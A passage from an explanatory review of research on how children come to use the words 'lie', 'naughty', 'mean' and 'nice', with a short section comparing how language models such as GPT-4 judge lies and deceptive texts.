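Some evidence suggests that identifying a lie and judging it morally draw on different abilities. Vendetti (2019) found that children's identification of lies and truths was related to whether they understood that someone can hold a false belief. Their moral judgments and the punishments they chose were related to a harder skill, understanding what one person believes about another person's beliefs. These correlations can't show that either ability causes children's answers, but they suggest that some children who misuse "lie" are more like Ivy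 than like Nora.

Setting can also affect whether children call a statement a lie. In *The definition of lie*, an essay from 1987, Sweetser (2012) argues that the meaning of "lie" depends on a culture's models of how people exchange information. When someone politely praises a dull present, for instance, nobody expects a factual report. Researchers tested this idea in China and found that the speaker's intent and the setting both influenced whether children called a statement a lie, but only the intent influenced how children and adults judged it morally.

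But the two are not fully separate in young children. In *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior*, Chinese four- and five-year-olds were more likely to see an untrue statement as the truth, and approved of it more, when it benefited both sides than when it benefited only the speaker. The children seem to withhold the word "lie" because they like what the speaker did. This is underextension, the opposite of Nora's error.

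Adults mostly judge whether someone lied separately from how wrong the act was. Shurakov (2025), in *Experimental Contribution to Contemporary Ordinary Language Philosophy*, describes a story in which George asks his flatmate Hans to sneak peanuts into Frida's dinner. When Frida asks, George says truthfully, "I didn't put any peanuts in the meal." In one version Frida dislikes the taste of peanuts, and in the other she has a deadly allergy. People were about equally willing to say that George lied in both versions, but their moral ratings hardly differed either, which weakens the comparison. Shurakov and a colleague then compared situations where lying was forbidden with ones where it was obligatory. Judgments of whether someone had lied differed in one experiment, but not in a better-controlled version.

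The distinction also matters in court. *Children's conceptual knowledge of lying and its relation to their actual behaviors* discusses rules that require child witnesses to show that they understand what a lie is. The rules are based on the assumption that children who understand lying are more likely to tell the truth, but the paper reports only limited evidence for this. A witness like Nora might call an honest mistake a lie and still know that she mustn't trick the judge.

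### What language models do with the word

No published study seems to have tested whether current language models call sincere false statements lies. The closest experiment used statements that are true but misleading, like George's. Shurakov and his colleagues gave GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, ten such stories and a control story from an earlier study of people in ten countries. They collected 30 responses to each story in each of six languages. They asked for a moral rating before asking whether the speaker had lied or whether the statement was false.

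GPT-4 classified statements as lies 71% of the time, compared with 57% for people, and as false 42% of the time, compared with 49% for people. It must therefore often have classified a statement as both true and a lie. A young child who equates lies with false statements would instead say that George didn't lie, because Hans had put the peanuts in and George's statement was therefore true.

Adults are split on these stories, so it would be too strong to call GPT-4's answers errors. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychological studies with four models and found that effects seen in people tended to be larger in the models, partly because the models' answers varied less. GPT-4's 71% may be another example, since only a small majority of people gave the same answer. George means to deceive and Ben doesn't, so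 this result doesn't show what GPT-4 would say about Ben.

Research on lie detection offers a more suggestive parallel with children. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to argue for a statement in writing and to report whether they believed it. A text counted as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the statement, whether or not the statement was true. Language models did little better than chance at picking out the deceptive texts. Given simple instructions, the models, including larger ones, labelled most texts truthful. When they explained their answers, they often treated factual correctness as a sign of honesty.

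This resembles what Nora does, but Nora knows what Ben believes. The models had only the text and no information about the writer's beliefs, so accuracy was one of the few clues available. An adult given only the text might use it too.

Lie-detection results also vary widely between studies. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, models judged 67% to 99% of messages honest, depending on the set-up, compared with 59% to 64% for people. Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* reports the opposite bias in another set of experiments, where models correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. A model that often answers "lie" in one of these tests may be biased towards judging speakers dishonest without misunderstanding the word.

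Other benchmarks use the adult definition of lying without testing whether models use it too. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) checks whether a model's statements match its own apparent beliefs, so a sincere mistake counts as inaccurate, not dishonest. Nora's use of "lie" ignores this distinction, but the benchmark applies it only to the model's own statements and doesn't ask the model to apply it to anyone else. *TactfulToM* (2025) tests whether models understand white lies in conversations that make clear who knows the truth. It warns that a model can sometimes get the right answer from word associations without working out what anyone believes.

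A test of the word "lie" could combine these methods with Coleman and Kay's eight stories. It would state what the speaker believes and ask "Did he lie?" and "Did he do anything wrong?" in separate conversations, so that one answer couldn't influence the other. It should also include cases where the two answers differ, such as a white lie about a present, which most people forgive, and George's true statement to someone with a deadly allergy, which is appalling even if it isn't a lie.

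A current model would probably get Ben's story right, because explanations of the difference between lies and mistakes are common in books and online. Early checkpoints of a small model would be more informative. If they labeled Ben a liar but rated him as having done nothing wrong, they would be making the same error as the children in Wimmer's study.

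## "Naughty": how children judge accidents and failed attempts

Research on how children use "naughty" goes back to a pair of stories by Piaget, in which one child makes a large ink stain by accident and another makes a very small one on purpose. *The development of intent-based moral judgment* (Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues, 2013) recounts that young children thought the large accidental stain was worse, whereas older children thought the small deliberate one was. *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments* (Van de Vondervoort and Hamlin, 2018) describes a similar pair, in which one child accidentally breaks fifteen cups and a disobedient child breaks one. Children did not judge the disobedient child more harshly until they were about eight to ten.

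The stories in each of these pairs differ in both intention and amount of damage, so Piaget's question can show that damage outweighs intention in a particular pair, but not that a child ignores intention. Suppose a girl gives one point of naughtiness for a bad intention and two for a large stain. She gives the accidental large stain two points and the deliberate small stain one, so she picks the accident as naughtier, just as a child who ignored intentions would. But if both stains were large, she would say the deliberate one was naughtier.

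To separate the effects of intent and outcome, researchers vary them independently, which gives four cases. The table uses a story from Cushman and colleagues about a boy who throws a ball. The last column averages how often four-year-olds said he was naughty and how often they said he should be punished.

| What the boy does | Did he mean harm? | Is there harm? | Condemned by four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
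| Aims at the mirror and breaks it | Yes | Yes | 90% |
| Aims at the toy bin and breaks the mirror (accidental harm) | No | Yes | 59% |
| Aims at the mirror, but the ball lands in the bin (attempted harm) | Yes | No | 45% |
| Aims at the bin and gets the ball in | No | No | 17% |

The first and last rows come from a small preliminary study, and the middle two from the main experiment, which also used other stories. A broken mirror raises condemnation by 42 percentage points when the boy means no harm, and a bad intention raises it by 28 points when nothing breaks. So four-year-olds consider both intention and damage, but give more weight to the damage.

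### "Naughty" and "should be punished"

In the main experiment, Cushman and colleagues tested 293 children aged four to eight at the Museum of Science in Boston. Each child heard one story about accidental harm and one about attempted harm, both in the same setting. The stories involved events such as spilling paint, taking an apple from a shop or pushing someone over. After each story, the child said whether the character had wanted the bad thing to happen and whether it had happened. The child then answered yes or no to whether the character should be punished and whether he was "a bad, naughty boy". The experiment can't show whether children use "bad" and "naughty" differently, because one question contained both words.

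The researchers left out answers to any story a child had misunderstood, which removed 28% of the four-year-olds' answers and 2% of the eight-year-olds'. On the first story they heard, older children condemned accidents much less often than younger ones. About 70% of children at every age condemned failed attempts.

On the second story, the pattern reversed. Older children condemned failed attempts more than younger children did, but condemned accidents about as much. Cushman and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that the first story draws a child's attention to one feature, which the child then looks for in the second. A four-year-old who has just judged a story about a broken mirror may mainly notice that nothing broke in a story about a failed attempt. The researchers therefore treat answers to the first story as the better guide to what children spontaneously think.

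This makes it hard to describe a typical four-year-old's pattern of errors. On the first story, four-year-olds resembled Lena, the imaginary child who called Mia mean for both accidents and failed attempts. When they heard a story about an attempt after one about an accident, they were more like Omar, who called nobody mean unless the tower fell.

Children also answered the questions about naughtiness and punishment differently. Among children who judged an accident first, 34% of those asked about naughtiness called the character naughty, whereas 53% of those asked about punishment would punish him. For attempts, 77% called him naughty and 56% would punish him. So children gave more weight to intention when judging naughtiness and more to damage when deciding on punishment. Four-year-olds showed no such difference, but the gaps for accidents and attempts added up to 26 percentage points at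 age five and 46 at age eight.

### Does "naughty" change first?

Cushman and colleagues used these answers to test two hypotheses. The parallel hypothesis is that children get better at a general skill, such as working out what other people think or holding back a first reaction, and that this simultaneously changes whom they call naughty and whom they would punish. The constraint hypothesis is that children first form a new idea of wrongdoing that depends on what the person intended, which changes whom they call naughty. Later, it also changes whom they would punish, because they come to think that punishment should depend on wrongdoing.

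The first test was a mediation analysis, which asks whether one age trend can account for another. It had three steps:

1. The researchers confirmed that older children were less likely to punish accidents.
2. They held the answer about naughtiness constant, in effect comparing children who had given the same answer. Older children were now no more lenient about punishment than younger ones. The change in "naughty" accounted for 98% of the age trend in punishment.
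3. They swapped the two questions. Among children who had given the same answer about punishment, older ones were still less likely to call the character naughty. Punishment accounted for only 27% of the age trend in "naughty".

The parallel hypothesis predicts similar percentages in both directions. When the researchers used only the first story, the difference was smaller but still large (75% versus 28%).

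The second test varied the order of the questions. If children base their views on punishment partly on whether someone was naughty, thinking about naughtiness first should make them more lenient about accidents. It did, as only 30% of those who answered the naughtiness question first would punish the character, compared with 52% of those who answered the punishment question first. The order had almost no effect on whether children called the character naughty, which 27% did when that question came first and 24% when it came second. Four-year-olds showed no sign of this pattern, as we would expect if they had not yet formed the new idea of wrongdoing.

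Together, these results suggest that children's use of "naughty" depends on intention at an earlier age than their judgments about punishment do. But each child took part only once, so the study can't show that any individual child changed in this order. The uneven percentages could also arise if a single ability lay behind both answers but children answered the punishment question more haphazardly. Their punishment answers would then be a poor measure of that ability, so holding them constant would leave most of the age trend in "naughty" in place.

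The constraint hypothesis also doesn't explain why most four-year-olds already condemn failed attempts. Cushman and colleagues tentatively suggest that young children react to two warning signs, a bad result and a bad kind of act, such as pushing someone. An attempted push is a bad kind of act even if nobody falls. But to excuse an accident, a child must treat the lack of a bad intention as a reason not to blame someone, and neither warning sign provides that reason. The evidence is mixed. In one earlier study, young children mostly thought it acceptable to hit an animal that likes being hit, but in another, most thought it wrong to hit a person who can't feel hurt.

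### Asking about the person instead of the act

Some experiments have found a much stronger focus on outcomes, even in adults. *The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew, 2016) reran two of them, by Zelazo, Helwig and Lau (1996) and Helwig, Zelazo and Wilson (2001). In one story, Kevin wants to scare Rob with a tarantula, but the shopkeeper has put a puppy in the box by mistake. In another, a girl tries to stroke her pet, but it jumps up and she hits it.

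The original studies asked about the act, with questions such as "Is it okay for Kevin to give Rob a puppy?" Someone who knows that Kevin is being spiteful can still say yes, because there is nothing wrong with giving a friend a puppy. In the 2001 study, 92% of adults based their answers only on the outcome. They rated failed attempts to upset someone 4.83 on average, on a scale from 1 (really, really bad) to 5 (really, really good).

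Nobes and colleagues asked 138 children and 31 adults the original question about two stories each. For two other stories, they asked the same participants about the person instead: "Is Kevin good, bad or just okay?" After each question, they also asked whether the character should get into trouble. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the outcome, meaning that they condemned an accident or let off a failed attempt.

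| Age | "Is it okay to...?" | "Is he good, bad or just okay?" | Trouble, after the question about the act | Trouble, after the question about the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 97% | 46% | 56% | 45% |
| 5–6 | 95% | 29% | 58% | 47% |
| 7–8 | 95% | 16% | 45% | 30% |
| Adults | 99% | 12% | 27% | 19% |

The adults' answers changed the most, but their opinion of Kevin probably didn't, since the original question hadn't asked about him. A language model that seems to ignore intentions might likewise just be answering the question as worded.

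Wording can't be the whole explanation, though. The youngest children still followed the outcome in nearly half of their answers about the person. Piaget and Cushman's team had both asked about the person too, and found that young children gave outcomes a good deal of weight. A child who judged one character by intention was no more likely than others of the same age to do so the next time, so the children didn't fall into two groups, one judging by outcome and the other by intention.

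The table gives some support to the order that Cushman and colleagues proposed. After the question about the person, four- and five-year-olds followed the outcome about equally often in judgments of the person and judgments about trouble. Five- to six-year-olds followed it in 29% of judgments of the person and 47% of judgments about trouble.

But Nobes and colleagues also report a separate experiment with the opposite order effect. Children and adults gave intention more weight in their punishment judgments when the punishment question came first, whereas children in Boston had done so when the "naughty" question came first.

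### Carelessness, and what parents know

A child might also blame Ethan, who accidentally gives his friend a tarantula, for not looking in the box. The child would be judging the facts harshly, but not necessarily misusing "naughty". Similarly, Ivy understood "lie" but reached the wrong verdict because she thought Ben knew where the biscuits were.

Nobes, Panagiotaki and Pawson had found in 2009 that children condemned accidents less when the character in the story had been careful. Cushman and colleagues point out that the careful characters in those stories often did less to cause the harm. In one story, a careless girl holds a puppy with one hand and drops it, whereas a careful girl holds it securely and it jumps. Children may excuse the careful girl because they think the puppy caused the accident.

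In *The Development of Intention-Based Morality* (2017), Nobes, Panagiotaki and Engelhardt used the same stories and the question about the person to test carelessness and forgetfulness. In the first experiment, they asked 75 children and adults what the character had been trying to do, corrected wrong answers, and then immediately asked for a judgment. In the second, with 99 other participants, they also said that the character had been careful and showed a picture of the character being careful.

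Both changes seem to have made punishment depend more on intention. In the 2016 study, people punished attempts 0.33 points more than accidents on a scale from 0 (no trouble) to 2 (a lot). The difference rose to 0.58 with the reminders and to 0.78 with both the reminders and the information about care, though the second increase was not statistically reliable. In the second experiment, even four- and five-year-olds punished attempts more than accidents, and from age five to six, children based punishment on intention as much as adults did. Judgments of whether the character was good or bad hardly changed.

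But the changes affected adults about as much as young children, so carelessness and forgetfulness can't explain why young children judge by outcomes more than adults do. Also, about a third of the four- to six-year-olds said the characters had been careless right after hearing that they had been careful. Nobes and colleagues accept a "weak" version of the shift from outcome to intention, in which young children judge mainly by intention but give outcomes more weight than adults do.

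They also argue that their results reverse the order proposed by Cushman and colleagues, because children reached the adult level for punishment first. However, that level may be easier to reach, because adults in the 2016 study followed the outcome slightly more often when deciding on punishment than when judging the person. The scale for judging the person also included a neutral answer, "okay", which the punishment scale lacked. Children could therefore match adults earlier on punishment even if they first consider intention when judging who is "naughty".

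Another of their questions raises a more serious doubt about the constraint hypothesis. When someone based the punishment on the outcome, Nobes and colleagues asked whether the parents should tell the character off if they found out what she had tried to do. In the 2016 study, four- and five-year-olds then switched to following the intention in 72% of these cases, and adults in 93%. Perhaps people had first answered as though the parents could see only the result. The question may also have reminded them of the intention. And because Nobes and colleagues asked it only when people had followed the outcome, answers could switch only towards the intention.

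If children do think about what parents can see, that might explain the gap between "naughty" and punishment in Boston without a new idea of wrongdoing. Parents have a reason to punish someone if they find a broken mirror, but not if they find a ball in its bin. The gap might grow with age because older children keep better track of what parents know. To test this, researchers could tell children before they judge that the parents know both what the character intended and what happened.

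### Puppets and false beliefs

Following a story takes a lot of attention and memory for a three-year-old, so Van de Vondervoort and Hamlin used live puppet shows adapted from experiments with infants. A duck struggles to open a box with a toy inside. One rabbit tries to help, but the duck doesn't get the toy. Another rabbit slams the lid shut, but the duck gets the toy in the end. The child then says which rabbit was nicer and which should get in trouble.

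Four-year-olds chose the rabbit that tried and failed to help as nicer about 90% of the time. Three-year-olds at first did no better than chance, in a version where the unhelpful rabbit slammed the lid once and the failed helper tried to open it three times. When the unhelpful rabbit also made three attempts, three-year-olds chose the failed helper as nicer 79% of the time and picked the unhelpful rabbit for punishment just as often.

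These results show that three-year-olds can judge by intention rather than outcome when the intention is obvious. But choosing between two rabbits is easier than deciding whether one of them is naughty. The failed helper also does no damage, since the duck already couldn't open the box. An accident in which a well-meaning person causes damage is a harder test.

Outcomes still affected four-year-olds' judgments of the puppets in some cases. When both rabbits tried to help, four-year-olds tended to say that the successful one was nicer and that the other should get in trouble. When both tried to stop the duck, neither three- nor four-year-olds consistently judged the successful rabbit differently from the one that failed.

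Mistakes are harder for children to judge than accidents. Proft and Rakoczy (2019), in *The ontogeny of intent-based normative judgments*, told stories to 70 five-year-olds, 70 seven-year-olds and 48 adults. In one, Grandma's flowers die because they get the wrong fertiliser. Lisa uses it on purpose, Kathrin trips and knocks it off the shelf, and Maja uses it because someone has put it in the wrong box. Maja's mistake is like Ben's about the biscuits. She pours out the box on purpose, but she has a false belief about what is in it.

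Adults excused Kathrin and Maja to about the same degree. Children excused accidents like Kathrin's more than mistakes like Maja's, and five-year-olds didn't reliably judge people who made such mistakes more leniently than people who did the damage on purpose. Proft and Rakoczy attribute the difference to an extra step in judging Maja. A child only has to see that Kathrin isn't to blame because she didn't mean to do it, but must first work out from Maja's false belief that she didn't mean to kill the flowers.

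To see whether five-year-olds can take that extra step, Proft and Rakoczy asked 32 of them only whether the characters had acted intentionally. The children did better than guessing, saying yes 66% of the time for deliberate harm and 33% of the time for mistakes. After a further experiment, Proft and Rakoczy concluded that young children can in principle excuse a mistake but often don't combine the steps without help.

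People of all ages also gave more weight to intentions when judging harm than when judging violations of an arbitrary rule, such as painting an elephant green when the rule called for blue. This makes sense if "wrong" sometimes just means "incorrect". A chess player who doesn't know the rules can make a wrong move without deserving blame.

*False Belief Understanding and Moral Judgment in Young Children* (Ochoa, Rodini and Moses, 2022) examines whether children who recognise a false belief can use it in a moral judgment. In the first study, Bobby wants to give Jacob either a kitten or a skunk, but the animals switch containers while Bobby is away. Five-year-olds who understood that Bobby was mistaken judged him more favourably when he meant well than when he meant harm. Four-year-olds who understood the mistake generally didn't make this distinction, but did in a second study with a simpler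 task.

In both studies, however, children struggled to base rewards and punishments on Bobby's intention. This again fits the idea that intention affects children's judgments of the person before it affects their judgments about punishment. It also suggests that understanding what Bobby believes isn't enough for children to judge punishment as adults do.

### What could explain the change?

Growing understanding of other minds is part of the explanation. Ochoa and colleagues describe an experiment by Killen and others in which a boy clearing up throws away a bag without knowing it contains a classmate's cupcake. Children who didn't understand his false belief were more likely to think he had bad intentions and to want him punished. But Cushman and colleagues excluded answers from children who misunderstood what the character wanted, and younger children still condemned accidents more often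 than older children did, even though they could report that a boy they called naughty hadn't meant to break the mirror.

Such a child may find it hard to hold back a reaction to the broken mirror. This ability, which psychologists call executive control, develops throughout childhood. In a study by Buon and others, even adults judged more by outcome while busy with a demanding task. In another, by Gvozdic and others, five- to eight-year-olds who had learned not to focus too much on the consequences judged much as adults do. This suggests that many children who condemn accidents already know that intentions matter.

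Cushman and colleagues reply that neither ability explains why children's answers about naughtiness and punishment differ, because both questions require a child to understand the intention and disregard the damage. That assumes the damage affects both answers equally. If a broken mirror makes children think of punishment more than of naughtiness, getting better at disregarding the damage could change their answers about naughtiness first. But children would then be applying different standards to the two questions, which is a large part of what Cushman and colleagues claim.

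Conceptual change is therefore still a possible explanation, though the evidence doesn't require it. The order of development is better supported. In Boston and in Ochoa and colleagues' experiments, children's judgments of the person depended on intention before their judgments about punishment did, and the percentages from 2016 show a similar pattern. The weak version of the shift has appeared with every wording and procedure tried so far. Four-year-olds use intentions in their judgments, but a good intention excuses damage less reliably for them than it does for adults.

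### Adults also weigh outcomes

Adults also consider outcomes. Cushman and colleagues give the example of two nannies who each leave a baby in a locked car on a hot day while they shop. One car's vents happen to stay open and the baby is unharmed. The other car's vents close and the baby dies. People tend to consider the two actions equally wrong but to punish the second nanny much more. Philosophers call this problem "moral luck", because chance affects how we judge people who behaved the same way.

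A harmful outcome can also reduce punishment. Suppose a man shoots at someone and misses, and lightning then kills the victim. People assign the shooter less blame and punishment than if the victim had survived. Cushman and colleagues suggest that a death makes people look for its cause, which draws their attention away from the shooter. When nobody dies, they concentrate on what he was trying to do.

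Children's answers to these stories therefore have to be compared with adults' answers to the same question. A child who would punish the second nanny more severely than the first is judging much as adults do, even though adults would not call only the second nanny naughty.

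## "Mean" and "nice": how children move from motive to character

A child who calls Mia naughty for kicking over Ben's tower is judging what Mia did. "Mean" can also describe the act, but anyone who thinks Mia is a mean person expects her to be unkind again, to other children and over other toys.

Psychologists test this understanding with three kinds of question. The table gives an example of each, adapted from a 2007 study by Liu, Gelman and Wellman.

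| What the child has to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Name a trait from an act | Mia pulls the cat's tail. Is she nice or mean? |
| Predict an act from a trait word | Mia is mean. Ben falls over and cries. Will she help him or laugh? |
| Predict an act from another act | Mia pulls the cat's tail. Ben falls over and cries. Will she help him or laugh? |

Predicting one act from another is hardest because it combines the other two skills. The child has to work out from how Mia treated the cat that she is mean, and then predict from that how she will treat Ben. *Person Perception in Young Children Across Two Cultures* (Chen, Corriveau and Harris, 2016) reports that the four-, five- and seven-year-olds in the 2007 study predicted better when they heard the word "mean" than when they heard only what the character had done.

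### Why trait understanding seemed to come late

In early studies, researchers often asked children to predict one act from another. In 1984, Rholes and Ruble found that children under nine could call a boy generous for sharing his lunch but had trouble predicting that he would be generous again. Since a trait is supposed to last, psychologists concluded from results like this that children don't understand traits until middle childhood.

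The children were also given little evidence. In a 1981 study by Heller and Berndt, five-year-olds didn't distinguish between a character who had shared with two people and one they knew only by age and sex. Boseovski and Lee (2006), in *Children's Use of Frequency Information for Trait Categorization and Behavioral Prediction*, point out that most of these studies gave one or two examples of behaviour, or a summary such as "Sam always shares with Sally". *Children's Understanding of Traits as Causal Mechanisms Based on Desires* (1995) suggests another difficulty. Four-year-olds expected a trait to affect behaviour only in situations like the one they had heard about, whereas older children expected it to affect behaviour in other situations too. A four-year-old might take the cat's tail as a reason to worry about the dog, but not about Ben.

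Children may find concrete abilities easier to reason about, perhaps because "strong" is less abstract than "mean". *Selective Cooperation in Early Childhood* reports that young children who see someone lift a heavy object or name things correctly can use this to predict how well the person will do on a later task.

Chen and colleagues tested the hard kind of prediction using simple words and vivid behaviour. They first showed photographs of eight children to 59 European American children in Boston and 45 children in Taipei, all aged four to six. A short story with each photograph described something the child did, such as helping to set the table or pulling a dog's tail. More than 90% of the participants in each city correctly sorted all eight children into "nice" and "mean".

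In a second experiment, 74 Taiwanese children heard similar stories and later predicted what each character would do, for instance whether he would open a door for someone whose arms were full of toys. They chose the action that matched the character's earlier behaviour about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The younger half of the group did better than chance even though they couldn't reliably pick out which of two nice acts, or two mean ones, the character had performed. They seem to have kept an impression of the character after forgetting the details.

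So children of four or five can predict one act from another, but far less reliably than they can name the trait. It is also unclear which trait they were using. Some children labelled the characters aloud unprompted. Most of these said "nice" and "mean", but a few said "good" and "not good", or "right" and "wrong". A child who judged each character only as good or bad, rather than as nice or mean, could have predicted just as well, because one of the two possible actions was always nice and the other mean.

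The cultural comparison has a similar limit. East Asian adults are more likely than European American adults to think that character can change and depends on circumstances, so Chen and colleagues had reason to expect fewer trait judgments from children in Taipei. They found almost no difference, but nearly everyone got the task right, so it couldn't have shown much of a difference. Only the Taiwanese children made predictions, so those can't be compared across cultures.

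### From motives to traits and back

The word "mean" depends on motive, so a child needs more than a good-or-bad label to use it as adults do. Heyman and Gelman tested this in *Young children use motive information to make trait inferences* (1998). Four age groups of 18 people each heard six stories in which a character's action made someone else feel good or bad. The character's motive was positive, negative or incidental (the effect on the other person was a by-product).

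The table applies this design to a new example, in which Mia gives Ben a toy spider. It shows how someone who judged Mia only by her motive would describe her.

| Why Mia gives Ben the spider | Ben is delighted | Ben is upset |
|---|---|---|
| To please him | Nice | Nice |
| To frighten him | Mean | Mean |
| To clear a space on her shelf | Neither | Neither |

Someone who judged only by Ben's face would call Mia nice throughout the first column of answers and mean throughout the second. Heyman and Gelman found that young children did use the motive, but the other person's feelings also influenced them somewhat, much as damage influences whom children call naughty. Boseovski, Chiu and Marcovitch (2013) cite the study in *Integration of Behavioral Frequency and Intention Information in Young Children's Trait Attributions* as evidence that outcomes can sway even older children.

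A year later, Heyman and Gelman (1999), in *The Use of Trait Labels in Making Psychological Inferences*, reversed the question and asked what children infer about a person's mind from the words. For example, would a girl who discovers that she has upset another child feel worse if she is nice or if she is mean? The first study tested 48 participants, from kindergartners to adults, and the second gave a simpler version to 30 four-year-olds. Even the four-year-olds drew different conclusions from the two labels and expected a nice child to be upset by the harm.

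This is better evidence of understanding than sorting photographs is. A child who merely matched good words with good feelings would expect the nice girl to be happier. To expect her to feel bad, the child must know that nice people care how others feel. A third study, with 30 four-year-olds, extended the result to the less evaluative word "shy".

Understanding what people want may help children give such answers. *Children's Understanding of Traits as Causal Mechanisms Based on Desires* reports that three- to seven-year-olds predicted characters' emotions more accurately if they understood that people want different things. A child who thinks everyone wants Ben to be happy can't see why a mean girl might enjoy seeing him cry.

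Once children see how someone behaves, the label may matter less. In *Character Disposition and Behavior Type*, preschoolers judged characters labelled nice or mean who helped, shared, insulted someone or hurt someone. The labels affected judgments of the good acts more consistently than judgments of the bad ones. Perhaps preschoolers question a mean child's motive for a kind act but think an insult is bad whoever says it.

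### One good act, several bad ones

A child who pays attention to motives still has to decide how much behaviour justifies a trait word. Boseovski and Lee ran two experiments on this, each with 96 children aged three to six. The children heard what a character, such as Billy, did on six school days. In the good version, Billy shares a toy with a boy who doesn't have one; in the bad version, he grabs a boy's snack. He does this on either one day or five, and plays by himself on the others.

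The children then predicted whether Billy would share or take something next time, and said what kind of boy he was. If they didn't answer, the researcher offered the choices "nice", "mean" and "not nice or mean". Billy met a different child each day in one experiment and the same child each day in the other.

| | Different child each day | Same child every day |
|---|---|---|
| "Nice" after good acts | As common after one act as after five | As common after one act as after five |
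| "Mean" after bad acts | As common after one act as after five, but less common than "nice" after good acts | More common after five acts than after one |
| Predicting more of the same | More common after bad acts than after good ones | More common after five acts than after one |

This is the source of the often-cited finding that one good act is enough for "nice" but "mean" takes several bad ones. A press release on Newswise quotes Boseovski as saying that both experiments showed it. According to the paper, only the experiment with a single playmate did, and its result was close to the usual cut-off for significance (p = 0.044). When Billy met a different child each day, the amount of evidence made no difference to either word. Adults see treating many people badly as a stronger sign of a mean character than treating one person badly many times, but Boseovski and Lee think that young children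 had trouble keeping track of so many playmates.

Boseovski and Lee also acknowledge that taking a snack may be a less typical example of being mean than sharing is of being nice. In the story, a teacher tells Billy not to take things again. If he then behaves for several days, even an adult might hesitate to call him mean. Boseovski and Lee tested no adults, so we can't tell how many of the children's answers were errors.

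The children's predictions also suggest that a four-year-old who says "he's nice" may mean little more than "he did a nice thing", and may not yet be describing a lasting feature of the person. In the experiment with a single playmate, four-year-olds readily gave Billy a fitting label after one act, but even after five acts they predicted his next one no better than chance. Five- and six-year-olds predicted better than chance, but only after five acts.

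In the 2013 study, Boseovski and colleagues added intention to the design. In their stories, Jane either gives her classmate Meg a toy on purpose or forgets it at lunch, so that Meg gets it. The 128 children mostly judged Jane favourably, although about half had heard only about forgotten toys. Calling her nice for that overextends the word, since Meg's good luck isn't evidence that Jane is kind. But the children did distinguish the cases when predicting Jane's behaviour, and were most likely to expect another gift if she had given several on purpose.

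### The positivity bias

Psychologists call this readiness to apply favourable trait words on less evidence than unfavourable ones a positivity bias. Some use the term more broadly, for any tendency to interpret information in ways that preserve a good opinion of oneself or others. Boseovski (2010) reviewed the research and reported that the bias appears by age three, lasts through middle childhood and weakens somewhat by ten or eleven. In one of the studies covered, five- and six-year-olds still judged a character favourably when a single good act followed many bad ones, whereas nine- and ten-year-olds went by what the character usually did.

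In a 1991 study by Newman, six-year-olds thought good behaviour revealed more about a person than bad behaviour did, while ten-year-olds and adults thought the opposite. By adult standards, then, young children call too many people "nice" and too few "mean".

A related asymmetry may exist before children can talk. In *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions*, Zeng, Gill and Sommerville (2026) showed infants aged 12 to 24 months a scene with an aggressor, a victim and someone who protected the victim. The infants expected the protector to share fairly afterwards. In the first experiment, they also expected the aggressor to share unfairly, but in the second they showed no clear expectation about the aggressor. Gill and Sommerville had likewise found clear expectations only about helpful people. Infants may infer good character more readily than bad, or looking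 times may be too crude to measure what they expect of aggressors.

Not all children show this bias. About 5% to 10% of the children in Boseovski and Lee's experiments judged Billy unfavourably even after several good acts. Some children also tend to see hostile intentions in what others do, which an average across children doesn't show.

### Nelson's opposite result

Nelson's (1980) results seem to show the reverse. She told preschoolers four stories that combined a good or bad motive with a good or bad outcome. In one, a boy wants to throw a ball to someone but hits him by accident. About 40% of the preschoolers judged the actor negatively if either the motive or the outcome was bad. Only 10% judged him positively if either was good.

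These 40% resemble Lena, the imaginary girl who called Mia mean whenever the tower fell or Mia acted out of spite. Why are preschoolers so quick to condemn a boy with a ball but so slow to condemn Billy?

The two tasks are difficult for different reasons. Nelson's preschoolers judged a single event, in which a good motive might conflict with a bad outcome. Boseovski and Lee's participants judged a series of days in which Billy did only good or neutral things, or only bad or neutral ones, and had to decide whether he had done enough good or bad things to be called nice or mean. A child could let a bad motive or outcome outweigh a good one when judging a single event, and still think that one stolen snack is too little to make someone a mean boy.

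The words also matter. Nelson's preschoolers judged whether the actor was good or bad. Adults often say "bad boy" about a single misdeed, whereas "he is mean" sounds more permanent. But both studies asked about the person, so the difference can't simply be that one asked about acts and the other about character.

Memory explains part of Nelson's result. When the motive and the outcome didn't match, children tended to misremember the story so that they did. Some of the children who condemned the boy may have remembered him as throwing the ball at his friend on purpose. If so, their answers, like Ivy's about the biscuits, would be weak evidence of how they use the word. Nelson also found that children as young as three considered the motive in their judgments when the story made it explicit and easy to notice.

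Perhaps preschoolers notice bad behaviour but don't like to call people mean. In Boseovski and Lee's experiment with changing playmates, three- and four-year-olds predicted Billy's behaviour better than chance only if he had been taking things, yet children of all ages used "mean" less readily than "nice". In the second experiment of the 2013 study, where the outcomes were negative, children tended to expect more such outcomes whether or not the character had meant to cause them, but older children were more reluctant to say "mean".

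Boseovski and Lee thought this explanation unlikely, because most research shows that children are optimistic about other people's characters. They may have dismissed it too quickly, since a child who avoids harsh words will look optimistic in any study that asks her to choose a word. But children also make some optimistic predictions. In *'It's all good'*, Boseovski, Shallwani and Lee (2009) told 128 children aged three to six about characters who had repeatedly succeeded or failed with other people or with computers. The children predicted future success after successes, but didn't predict future failure after failures. Politeness can't account for that, although failing with a computer is different from taking someone's snack.

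A better test would ask the same children whether Billy did a mean thing, whether he is a mean boy, and whether they would leave their own snack next to him. Their answer about the snack would show what they expect him to do without making them say anything unkind. Indirect questions like this are also useful with language models, because training them to be polite could make them describe people's motives favourably.

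### How long meanness lasts

Young children also seem to think that people grow out of being mean. In *Children's and Adults' Beliefs about the Stability of Traits*, Kramer, Wood and colleagues (2021) told 198 participants (children aged four to ten, and adults) about babies, children and teenagers who were "medium nice" or "medium mean". Participants then said what each character had been like earlier in life or would be like later.

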